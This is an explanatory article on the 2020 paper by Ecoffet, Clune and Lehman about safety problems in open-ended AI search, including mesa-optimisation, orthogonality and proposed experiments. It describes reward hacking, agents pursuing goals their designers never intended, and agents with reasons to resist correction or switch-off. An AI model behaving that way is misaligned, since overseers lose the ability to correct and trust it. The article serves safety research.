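# Safety of Open-Ended AI: The 2020 Open Questions of Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman

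## What is open-ended search, and what did the 2020 paper ask?

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods meant to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed end goal. It is modeled on biological evolution, which has run for billions of years without a target and produced giraffes and human minds, among other things. Most attempts to do something similar on a computer come from artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether and how such a search can be constrained so that its products are safe.

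Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman posted the paper as a preprint on 12 June 2020 and published it in the proceedings of that year's Conference on Artificial Life, which met online from 13 to 18 July. All three did the work at Uber AI, the ride-hailing company's research group, though Clune had moved to OpenAI by the time the paper appeared. The paper is conceptual and contains no new experiments. They warn that they have few confident recommendations because hardly anyone had studied the problem.

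Most machine learning is what Ecoffet and colleagues call directed search. A formula, the objective function, defines the desired result, and an algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well. For example, a program that tells cats from dogs is trained by rewarding correct answers. In open-ended search, the designer instead sets up a way of making variants, a rule for which variants reproduce, and a world to try them in. The results, called artifacts, may be programs, robot controllers or whole simulated environments. The definition doesn't depend on the underlying algorithm, so it includes both evolution and gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical adjustment that trains most neural networks. Ecoffet and colleagues concentrate on searches that produce agents, systems that perceive and act.

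### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

The case for giving up the objective rests on a problem called deception, in which a score can keep rising while the search heads into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart fails and pushing them together, which seems like a step backwards, frees them. Their remedy, novelty search, ignores the goal when scoring and rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour.

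The experimenter first decides how to describe a behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the place where the robot ends up. Each new controller, a small neural network, then runs the maze, and the algorithm compares its end point with those of the current population and of an archive, a permanent store of behaviours that were highly novel when they first turned up. The novelty score is the mean distance to the k nearest of these. In the notation of Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*:

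ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours, and dist is usually straight-line distance. The highest scorers become parents, and random changes to their networks produce the next generation. Any behaviour that scores above a set threshold enters the archive, and the process repeats.

If k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its three nearest predecessors scores (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. Another that stops in a crowded corner, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 units from its nearest predecessors, scores 0.2 and will probably leave no offspring, even if the corner is right beside the exit. (Lehman and Stanley's own maze runs used squared distance, which changes the scores but still favours less crowded areas.) As a region fills up, robots that stop there score lower, so the search has to move elsewhere.

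In a maze whose dead ends point towards the goal, novelty search evolved a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. When the same evolutionary algorithm instead rewarded robots for ending close to the goal, it succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, no better than choosing parents at random (4 of 40). The result depended on the walls, however. When Lehman and Stanley opened up the maze so that robots could wander into empty space, where almost any stopping place is new, novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and the goal-directed version in 2.

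The designer of a novelty search still has some influence, through the world and the choice of what counts as a difference. The second choice matters a good deal. When Lehman and Stanley described each behaviour only by its distance from the goal, which lumps together robots at opposite ends of the maze, the search succeeded 11 times in 40.

Novelty search has no notion of quality. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, bring one back with an algorithm called MAP-Elites. The user picks a performance measure, say a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, say height and weight. Cutting each feature into intervals gives a grid of cells: tall and heavy, tall and light, and so on. A batch of random designs fills some of the cells, and then the algorithm repeats a short loop:

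1. Pick an occupied cell at random and take the design in it as the parent.
2. Mutate a copy of that design.
3. Test the copy, recording its speed, height and weight.
4. Put the copy in the cell that matches its height and weight if the cell is empty or the robot already there is slower; otherwise throw the copy away.

A slow, heavy robot therefore survives until a faster one of the same build is found. The grid is the archive. Offspring often land in a different cell from their parent, so a mediocre design of one kind can be the ancestor of an excellent design of another. Researchers call such ancestors stepping stones, but nobody can recognise them in advance.

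Neither method is fully open-ended, because the maze never changes and the grid has a fixed number of cells. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue more generally in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that a fixed environment limits what the search can find in the long run.

### Tierra and POET

Tierra, an early artificial-life system by the biologist Thomas Ray, has no performance score. Short programs copy themselves inside a shared computer memory, and those that copy themselves successfully become more common. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* compares processor time to energy and memory to raw material. Ray started the system with a single hand-written ancestor that contained only the code for self-replication. Parasites evolved from it and exploited other programs for what they needed. Programs immune to the parasites followed, as did hyper-parasites,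 and Ray (1995) also lists sociality and cheating among the interactions that emerged. For a safety researcher, the interesting part is that nobody wrote these interactions into the rules, which favour copying however a program does it.

Lehman and Stanley observe that Tierra and similar systems all eventually struggle to keep producing novelty, so existing systems fall short of being truly open-ended.

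POET, a system by Wang and colleagues, addresses the problem of the static environment by evolving problems along with their solutions. The problems are two-dimensional obstacle courses, and the solutions are neural networks that each control a two-legged walker. A run begins with flat ground and one untrained walker. POET then repeatedly mutates existing courses to make new ones (with wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground), trains each walker on its own course, and tests walkers on one another's courses, replacing a course's current walker when another does better.

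A course can produce new courses only once its walker scores 200, roughly enough to reach the far end. A new course is kept only if the walker that comes with it scores between 50 and 300, where 230 counts as a solution. This rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. Among those that remain, the most novel take priority.

Wang and colleagues took three hard courses that POET had both generated and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same optimiser. The best scores from five attempts at each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to move forward and then stop at the first serious obstacle, because a fall loses 100 points. A control method that built up gradually to POET's courses also failed on many of them. The experiment is small, and the supply of new courses is finite because there are only five obstacle parameters, each with a maximum value. But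 it makes the safety question harder, because detours through other courses made the hard ones solvable, and a designer who restricts those detours for safety may lose the solutions as well.

### Why the authors thought it urgent

A stick figure in an obstacle course is harmless, but Ecoffet and colleagues were considering where the research was heading. Machine-learning researchers had begun to automate parts of their own job, with algorithms that search for better network designs and others that learn how to learn. The logical, if ambitious, end of that trend is a search that runs its own AI research programme.

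Clune (2019) had already proposed this as a plan in *AI-GAs*. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would discover the architecture of a neural network, the learning algorithm that trains it and the environments in which it learns. Clune counted POET as a first step toward discovering environments, the least studied of the three parts and probably the hardest. On the alternative "manual path", people identify the building blocks of intelligence one at a time (there may be hundreds) and then work out how to combine them.

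Two arguments favour the AI-GA. First, learned components have a record of replacing hand-made ones, as they did in computer vision after 2012. Second, Darwinian evolution has already produced general intelligence, which no other method had done when Clune wrote. But evolution needed an enormous amount of computation, and Clune concedes that nobody knows how much of it a good abstraction of evolution could save. Clune thought the AI-GA was the more likely of the two to arrive first, though with high uncertainty.

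An AI-GA need not be open-ended. One built to pass the Turing test would stop once it succeeded. Conversely, an algorithm that generated new music forever would be open-ended but would never produce general intelligence. Clune doubts, however, that scoring intelligence directly could guide the search from the start. Selecting bacteria by their IQ test results, for example, would make no progress because they would all fail equally.

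Clune also called this research more dangerous than the manual path. The right ingredients might come together suddenly, and the scientist responsible might only find out afterwards. Designers would have less control over the values of the resulting AI, and a simulated world built on ruthless competition could produce deception and violence because they help an agent survive. These arguments rest on plausibility, not measurements, but they come from an advocate of the approach, who published partly because he reasoned that if this was the fastest route, somebody would take it anyway.

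### What the 2020 paper added

Ecoffet and colleagues use "AI safety" to mean the search for technical remedies when a system behaves in ways its designer did not intend, even though the code has no bugs. They divide safety problems into three classes, following a 2018 post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini on DeepMind's safety research blog, and illustrate the classes with a robot vacuum cleaner.

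- **Specification** problems arise when what the designer intended and what the system in practice optimises come apart. A vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and pick up the same dirt for ever.
- **Robustness** problems arise when conditions change. The vacuum meets a vase, which its training never included, and breaks it because it has no understanding that vases are fragile.
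- **Assurance** problems concern understanding and control: whether people can make sense of the vacuum's control policy, and whether they can switch it off easily and safely.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also uses this scheme to sort safety problems. The vacuum has one job and one reward, but in an open-ended search the designer's intentions, the algorithm's incentives and the resulting agents' aims can all differ, so each class of problem can arise in more places.

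A year earlier, Lehman (2019) had examined a related subject in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*. The paper took five safety problems from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues and described how each arises when evolution does the training: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a high score without the intended result), the effort human oversight requires, dangerous exploration, and situations absent from training. Reward hacking was already familiar in evolutionary computation. Karl Sims, who did early work on evolving virtual creatures, rewarded them for moving forward and got tall, rigid bodies that toppled over. Lehman suspected that researchers underrate such failures, because an experimenter who encounters one usually fixes the scoring and never reports it. The other problems seldom arise in simulated worlds that contain nothing of value to damage.

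Nearly all of this concerns evolution with a fitness function, or directed search. Lehman asks only in the discussion whether the safety agendas then popular in machine learning apply to a divergent creative process with no explicit objective. He leaves the question open and adds that someone should develop new agendas if the existing ones don't apply.

The 2020 paper attempts to do so. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search needs its own safety agenda, centred on the tension between creativity and control. They distinguish the levels at which a search can drift from its designer's intentions, examine biological evolution as if it had been a project to build beneficial intelligence, and propose experiments and benchmarks. To their knowledge nobody had done this before, although they credit Clune, and a 2017 essay by Kenneth Stanley, Lehman and Lisa Soros, with touching on the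 dangers. They take no position on whether control is possible at all. The starting conditions of such a search may be so far removed from its eventual products that nobody can predict what a small change will do. Or many different runs may converge on similar outcomes, and a designer could learn to exploit these higher-level regularities.

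## Why would an open-ended search be harder to control than ordinary training?

Ecoffet and colleagues begin their answer by distinguishing three levels at which a search can have a purpose. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including safety. The explicit incentives are the pressures written into the algorithm. The agent incentives are whatever an agent produced by the search in effect pursues once it can learn for itself. Problems can arise when the designer translates the ideal objective into explicit incentives, and again when a search using those incentives produces agents with incentives of their own.

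### From wishes to rules to agents

Suppose a fruit grower wants robots that bring in ripe apples without hurting the pickers or the trees. This is the ideal objective. An engineer builds a simulated orchard, fills it with varied robots and lets any robot that earns enough energy copy itself with small changes. Robots earn energy for the apples in their baskets. These rules are the explicit incentives, and they leave out the pickers and trees. The engineer hopes that competition for apples will produce skilful robots.

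An open-ended search for apple-picking robots could go wrong from the start. Taking apples from another robot's basket is easier than picking them, so robots that steal could multiply, much as parasites did in the artificial-life simulation Tierra. This would be a specification problem, because the rules would reward something the grower never wanted even though the code had no bug.

Now suppose the engineer bans raiding and good pickers evolve. Each robot has a small network that learns during its lifetime. The robots have come to pursue a heavy basket, because in the simulation only apples weigh anything. In a real orchard they load up with stones and tools. This is a robustness problem, because the agent incentive suited the world in which it evolved but can fail outside it. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of hunger, which kept our ancestors fed. But in rich countries, they note,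 obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. Assurance is also harder, because nobody wrote down what the robots pursue. The engineer has to study them to work that out, and to learn whether they will resist being switched off.

Directed search has the same gaps. An engineer who trains a robot arm to maximise ripe apples picked, minus damage done, can get the formula wrong, and the arm can learn the wrong behaviour even from a good formula. But the formula is at least an attempt to describe the robot the grower wants, and if the arm bruises fruit, the engineer can raise the penalty for bruising. In an open-ended search, the rules of the simulated orchard don't describe a good picker, so the engineer has no such description to correct.

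### Rules for a system of innovation

Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem indirectness and count it among the larger safety challenges of open-ended search. The designer's explicit incentives are guesses about which creative forces will eventually lead to good results. The researchers compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, an organisation that allocates research funds, or the creator of a large online game. A regulator who wants safer cars sets standards and taxes, and car makers respond, sometimes by finding a way round the rules. Similarly, a ban on raiding in the orchard might favour robots that block their rivals' access to the trees.

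Tighter rules can also slow progress. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that lead to better weapons. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists work on and whom they tell, and progress probably suffers badly. The paper leaves open how to design a system that gets most of the benefit at little risk.

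An open-ended system may also be unpredictable, because its members adapt to one another, traits that evolved for one use are put to another, and early accidents shape what follows. Interventions in ecosystems have backfired in unexpected ways. Cane toads released in Australia caused havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve, and "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production.

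Other cases support the hope that a designer could find regularities to exploit. Separate lineages have sometimes evolved similar adaptations. Breeders have also reshaped evolved species quickly, producing tame foxes in only 30 generations. Ecoffet and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter.

These examples are compatible, though, because the fox breeders selected animals directly for a trait they could observe, while the toads entered an ecosystem where every species could react. An engineer might likewise find it easier to breed safe behaviour into existing robots than to adjust the orchard so that safe robots emerge, but this would help only with behaviour the engineer can see and test.

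### The evolution argument

The paper's most provocative passage treats biological evolution as if its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial general intelligence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Evolution's explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which seemingly contains nothing about intelligence or benefit.
2. Evolution nevertheless produced human intelligence.
3. Human desires diverged from that incentive. Sexual desire encouraged reproduction, for example, but people can now satisfy it and use birth control.
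4. Reason, which first evolved because it aided survival, let people question their desires and build cultures with other aims. A society devoted entirely to maximising reproduction would discard love, justice and creativity as inefficient, so much of what people value depends on the divergence.
5. It may therefore be desirable for agents to transcend the incentives of the search that produced them.

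Much safety research tries to give an AI an accurate model of human preferences and to keep the AI's own aims from drifting away from that model. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that open-ended search may be fundamentally in tension with this top-down approach.

The weak point is the verdict in the fourth step, because the people who give it are products of the search. Designers of an open-ended AI would be in evolution's position. If their agents abandoned the original incentives and then declared their new values far superior, the designers would have little reason to be reassured. Stipulating that the goal was *beneficial* intelligence doesn't help, because humans also decide what counts as beneficial, and the species they have driven to extinction might have judged differently.

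The argument also rests on a single species, and Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that biology provides only one example of open-endedness. At most, this case shows that a divergence can turn out well by the standards of those who diverged. It doesn't show how often that happens.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues tell the same story as a warning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call evolution a base optimiser, a process that searches for good designs, and the human brain a mesa-optimiser, a design that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The inner alignment problem is the task of making the mesa-optimiser's goal match the base optimiser's. In their toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which from its success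 in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door. The danger is that an agent keeps its skill in new surroundings but pursues something its designers never intended.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman present evolution only as an evocative analogy and don't expect it to withstand intense scrutiny. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives one reason it might not: evolution selects genomes, which build brains, which then learn values, so selection never acts on the values themselves, whereas ordinary deep learning adjusts the network directly. But Hubinger and colleagues observe that this indirectness might return when a search designs network architectures, which is part of the plan for AI-generating algorithms. In that respect, the analogy fits open-ended search better than ordinary training.

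Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect more mesa-optimisers in varied surroundings. Suppose training has a total effort P to spend on preparing an agent for N situations, each of which needs a completely different strategy. Producing an agent that can put x units of its own effort into planning costs f(x), and training spreads what is left evenly over the situations. The effort that goes into each one is then:

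(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training can apply P = 1000 units of optimisation, and producing an agent that plans with x units in each situation uses f(x) = 10x of them (the numbers are invented for illustration). With 5 situations, an agent that does no planning gets 1000/5 = 200 units in each, while one that plans with x = 100 uses up all the training and gets only 100. With 50 situations, the first agent gets 20 and the second still gets 100. The more varied the world, the more training favours agents that plan for themselves. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They suggest that keeping tasks narrow could make mesa-optimisers less likely, but a search like POET, which keeps inventing new environments, would have to give up much of its variety to do that.

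### Would an intelligent agent outgrow a bad goal?

People came to question the desires that evolution gave them, but Ecoffet and colleagues don't conclude that any sufficiently intelligent agent would do the same. They accept that there is relatively strong philosophical support for the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The usual illustration is a superintelligent machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips. Such a machine could fully understand that its goal is trivial and still pursue it.

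For support, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman cite Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal can exist. He excludes goals too complicated for an agent to use and goals about the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Anyone who rejects the claim must believe that, for some goal, no evolutionary pressure could produce a highly capable agent that pursues it, which Armstrong finds extraordinarily hard to believe.

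But a claim about which agents can exist doesn't settle which ones a particular search will tend to find. Humans, with their loose bundle of drives, and paperclip maximisers are both possible. The hopeful reading of evolution depends on having a reason to expect agents more like humans, and the paper doesn't give one.

Bostrom adds that we can still predict what agents will do if orthogonality holds, and gives three ways to do so. If designers succeed in giving an agent the goal they chose, we can predict its behavior from that goal. If an AI is copied from a human mind, it may inherit human motives. Otherwise, we can consider what would be useful for almost any goal, such as staying in operation and keeping the goal unchanged. The first method is less reliable for open-ended search, which shapes an agent's goals only indirectly, and the second needs a human mind to copy. The third still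 works, but it implies that the agent would have reasons to resist correction.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that these concerns don't apply to language models. In Heylighen's view, language models absorb human values along with knowledge from human writing, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. Heylighen also argues that they have no drive to preserve themselves, because such drives come from natural selection among organisms that must keep themselves alive. If that is right, a search in which agents compete for energy to survive and reproduce could recreate that drive, so the argument is much less reassuring about such a search than about a chatbot.

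Ecoffet and colleagues also find possible hope in moral realism, the view that ethical rules can be objective truths. If it is correct, they suggest, a search may be more likely to produce agents that can reason their way to the moral judgments humans reach, though they note that philosophers dispute the view. Bostrom had already argued that an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. A forum post, *the domain of orthogonality*, objects that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they would rule out a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence. That follows only if skill at planning brings moral understanding, which Bostrom doubts.

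*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes, without relying on moral realism, that AI agents could converge on human values through their own evolution, provided they live in a society where cooperation continues to benefit everyone. That condition is demanding, especially if some agents become much stronger than the rest, but a designer can at least build a simulated world that meets it and see what evolves.

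### A harder problem or a different one?

Not everyone agreed that open-ended search needs a safety agenda of its own. Rohin Shah, reviewing the paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115* in 2020, was glad that somebody was working on the subject. But Shah expected the work to look very similar to what would be needed for general AI built by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a reward. Shah thought the same problems would need solving in both cases, though their difficulty would differ. The three levels fit this view, since Ecoffet and colleagues adapted them from earlier work on AI safety, including that of Hubinger and colleagues. Shah was most enthusiastic about studying how environments shape agents, because both approaches need it. One such question is what must be true of an environment for agents trained in it to become risk-averse.

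Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the challenges of open-ended systems "differ qualitatively" from those of static models and systems with a bounded task. In ordinary safety work, they say, researchers can check behaviour against a fixed objective and test a fairly stable model. An open-ended system has no fixed objective, keeps changing, and creates much of the unfamiliar territory it encounters.

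They build on a definition from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system is open-ended for a given observer if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. The observer watches the artifacts appear and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the loss, or prediction error, on artifact T when the observer has seen only the first t artifacts, and E for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

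- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at any point, something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more of the past always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty test because it shows nothing new once the observer has learned the pattern of the noise. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails the learnability test because the observer can't use the earlier kinds to predict the next.

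Here are some invented losses for a system that passes both tests:

| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on artifact 3 | Loss on artifact 4 | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | already seen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | already seen | already seen | 1 | 2 |

Losses rise along each row (novelty) and fall down each column (learnability). If the pattern continues forever, an inspector who stops after studying two artifacts will face losses that grow without limit on later ones. A single safety test before release therefore can't be relied on to cover what comes later. But an inspector who keeps watching always has a loss of 1 on the next artifact. Under the definition, the next step can remain as predictable as ever, even if the distant future is hard to predict now.

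An open-ended system also isn't necessarily harmful. A program that composed ever stranger music could meet both conditions without hurting anyone. A perfectly predictable machine can still be lethal. How predictable a system is depends largely on what the observer tries to predict. The grower may not know how next year's robots will pick apples, but may still know that their motors are too weak to injure anyone.

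Sheth and colleagues therefore have to add a measure of harm. An artifact counts as safe if its expected harm, given what the observer knows, stays below a threshold, and certification fails if an early artifact passes but a later one exceeds the threshold. This definition describes a failure but doesn't show that it will happen. They acknowledge that the parallel condition for alignment, in which later artifacts stop matching human values, doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

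Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman also place AI systems on a continuum from static to fully open-ended, with milder versions of several of the risks appearing along the way. That sounds more like Shah's difference in difficulty than a difference in kind. A difference in kind is more convincing for systems that extend their own standards of evaluation, because the designer no longer sets those standards. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that the mechanism that would make such a system open-ended would also make it hard to constrain, but the argument is conceptual and has not been tested experimentally.

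People can learn from a system without finding its flaws. Human experts have improved their play by studying self-taught Go programs, which Hughes and colleagues count as open-ended for those experts. But other researchers found strategies that beat such programs and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

The artifacts may also eventually become too complex for people to understand. An average Go player reaches this point with a superhuman program well before an expert does. Hughes and colleagues argue that once humans can no longer learn from a system, it is no longer open-ended for them, and it may be unsafe because they can't give it informed guidance. They conclude that any open-ended system worth building must help its human observers keep understanding what it produces. But the definition of open-endedness doesn't require this. A system would keep running after people had stopped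 understanding it, and it might still count as open-ended for another AI.

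## Which experiments did the authors propose, and what has been done?

Experiments can partly answer whether people can predict, steer and understand an open-ended search. Ecoffet and colleagues wanted researchers to study this question in representative but low-stakes systems, before any such search could produce general intelligence.

### Does the same search end in the same place?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if we rewound the tape of life and played it again. He argued, controversially, that human-level intelligence would probably not reappear. Ecoffet and colleagues find the evidence from Australia's long isolation and from laboratory evolution mixed, like the evidence from the tame foxes and the cane toads. They also suggest studying how human institutions handle risky discoveries, such as how security researchers try to disclose software flaws responsibly.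 It is unclear how well such lessons apply to a computer search.

A researcher can restore a computer search to an exact earlier state. The proposal is to run a search for a fixed period, save its state, and restart it many times from that state with different random seeds. If the copies develop very differently, chance events after the restart matter a great deal, and researchers can infer little about the other copies from a safety test on one.

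Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, did this with a directed search. They evolved 1,000 populations of programs that had to classify whole numbers as small, large or neither, and three populations found a perfect solution. They then restarted those three populations 100 times from each generation up to the solution and counted how many restarts succeeded. In one population, the success rate jumped from 1% to 40% in a single generation, while the best program's score stayed at 75%. Anyone watching only the score would have missed the moment when the outcome became likely, which would matter a good deal if the outcome were dangerous. But the method needs an outcome that has already happened, and it took roughly 37,000 restarts for three small populations.

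Some recent work with AI agents comes close to a fork. In *SEAR* (2026), a robotics experiment, three copies of an agent built on Anthropic's Opus model started with the same library, which had been evolved on earlier tasks, and explored a new family of tasks. They scored 26.7%, 34.1% and 0.5%. The third copy's low score seems to be due to a fault in the set-up rather than chance alone. A gripper offset was along the wrong axis, which the other two copies discovered on their own and the third did not. A rerun with the fault repaired scored 25.0%.

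Other experiments repeat a run from the beginning. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) reports five such runs. On easy tasks, all five ended with success rates of 97% or more. On hard ones, two reached 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that write notes to themselves after each web-browsing task. Adding this memory increased the variation between identical runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, because early luck affects the notes, which then affect later attempts. Each setting had only three runs, so the individual comparisons are rough.

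All these agents had set tasks, and the experiments compared their scores. It seems that nobody has yet forked an open-ended search and measured the safety of what it produces. Exact replay is also harder with language models. For example, *AgentGA* (2026) describes a system whose model calls use no random seed, so nobody can reproduce a run exactly, although a researcher could still save its state and branch from there.

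### Convergence in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that independent searches can converge. The team evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. A language model rewrote the warriors, and the MAP-Elites algorithm kept a varied stock of them. In each round, the team searched for a warrior that could defeat the winners of all earlier rounds. They ran this process 96 times, starting each run from a different human-written warrior.

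Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour by pitting each round's winner against 317 human-written warriors, one at a time, and recording its scores. The variance of these score lists across the 96 runs fell as the rounds went on, so the winners came to fight more alike. Their code did not converge, however. The team used a standard language tool to convert each program's text into a list of numbers, and the variance of those lists stayed about the same. The convergence in behaviour was weak and showed up only in the statistics of many runs. On the fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

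Forking a run tests how far copies with the same past diverge by chance. The Core War experiment tested whether runs with different pasts would converge under a common pressure, so it can't show how much a late accident matters within a run.

The runs also shared a language model, which may favour certain kinds of program. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so selection played no part. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Ordinary random mutation showed no comparable effect. This probably doesn't explain the Core War result, where the code stayed varied while behaviour converged. But it means a search driven by a language model may look predictable simply because the model keeps proposing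 the same things, which is undesirable in a system meant to invent.

### Steering through the incentives

Researchers might be able to predict a search but still be unable to steer it. To test whether they can steer it, Ecoffet and colleagues propose training a controller, a program that receives an exact statement of the ideal objective and sets the explicit incentives. The search then runs, the researchers score the resulting agents against the objective, and the controller adjusts. In the fruit grower's simulated orchard, the controller might change how much energy an apple is worth or how many rivals compete for it. In a cruder version, researchers try many combinations of selection pressures and environments, looking for any that reliably change the outcome.

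The controller would not solve the specification problem, because the experiment gives it a complete objective. A grower who forgets to mention the trees would still get robots that break branches, and an excellent controller might only produce those robots sooner. But if the controller failed even with a complete objective, the experiment would show that better ways of stating human wishes are not enough to make the search safe.

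Researchers have since built parts of such a controller. *Selecting for Selection* (2021) evolved neural networks that decide which members of a population reproduce. These networks matched or beat the strongest hand-made rules on three simple problems, but testing each one required running an entire evolutionary search, and the aim was always high fitness.

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, come closer to the indirect influence that the proposal describes. A researcher types a description, and their method looks for the rules of a simulated world that will come to resemble it:

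θ* = the θ that maximises E[ ⟨image(θ, T), text(T)⟩ ]

Here θ stands for the world's rules and starting state. A model trained on pictures and captions turns a snapshot of the world at time T into a list of numbers, image(θ, T), and does the same with the description for that time, text(T). The angle brackets denote how similar the two lists are, and E is the average over the chosen times. The researcher describes an outcome, and the method finds rules that lead to it. But each new description requires a new search, and the method judges only how the world looks. A picture of cells huddled together could score well for "cooperation" whether or not the cells cooperate.

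In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent steers a search while it runs. The agent reads the record of past attempts and edits the search procedure, for example the rule for choosing which candidates to build on. The edited procedure then produces several new candidates before the agent edits it again. As a precaution against reward hacking, the agents can submit candidates but can't see inside the evaluator or write their own scores. On two benchmarks, this method did 26% better, in relative terms, than the strongest rival. This result shows that editing the procedure can push a search towards a fixed score, but the experiments didn't require the search to satisfy a safety requirement that the score left out.

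### Human judgement inside the search

People could also guide the search directly. They might choose the parents, change the incentives partway through, stop an agent that is about to do harm, or breed the finished products further. Ecoffet and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which human choices made novelty search more efficient, and ask whether such choices could also make its products safer.

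Breeding by hand becomes monotonous and exhausting, as Lehman notes, so researchers either spread the work over many people or train a model to predict what people would choose. Such models had already worked in reinforcement learning by 2017, and the 2020 paper suggests using them to guide open-ended evolution.

Lehman and Clune both went on to work in this direction. A search can generate endless tasks that are new and learnable but dull. To address this, *OMNI* (2023) uses a foundation model, trained on large amounts of human writing, to judge which tasks are worth an agent learning next. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), uses a model to write new tasks as code. For each new task, it finds the most similar tasks in the archive and uses a model to judge whether the new one is interestingly different.

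*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) learns from people how to measure difference. A novelty search can succeed or fail depending on this measure, as Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments showed. The learned measure outperformed measures that a computer derived without human help, compared well with hand-made ones, and produced more varied pictures from an image generator. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a similar learned description of behaviour in MAP-Elites.

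These methods address scale, but they learn what people find interesting or different, and a dangerous artifact such as a new poison may be both. A designer could use the same kind of model to judge whether an artifact is safe, but the result would depend on how well the model judges artifacts unlike anything in its training data, which open-ended search is designed to produce.

### Understanding networks that nobody designed

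Selecting agents for safe behaviour doesn't explain why they behave safely. Interpretability research tries to explain this by examining the inside of a network, for instance by finding which inputs activate a particular neuron. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that these methods often require a person to analyse the results and are often designed for particular kinds of network. An open-ended search might invent its own architecture and learning rules, which would give researchers a problem like that of neuroscientists, who still haven't reverse-engineered the brain. Ecoffet and colleagues propose automating the analysis in the long term and, more immediately, testing how well existing methods work on the products of current searches.

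Some of the most relevant evidence comes from Picbreeder, a system in which people worked together to breed pictures, each drawn by a small neural network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) took the evolved network behind a picture of a skull and used gradient descent to train another network to draw practically the same skull. The two networks differed internally. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), neurons in the evolved networks often represent features that a person can recognise, whereas the trained copies tend to be disorganised, and altering their connections changes the picture incoherently.

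On this evidence, an open-ended search can produce networks that are easier to understand than those from ordinary training. But people had picked the parents, and their taste may have favoured tidy networks. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the people with AI models that can interpret images and got a promising result. It also gives two other possible explanations for this result. Its evolutionary method differs from gradient descent on a network with fixed wiring, and its picture of a skull differed from the earlier one from the start. These small networks also only draw pictures, and don't act in a world or invent new ways to learn.

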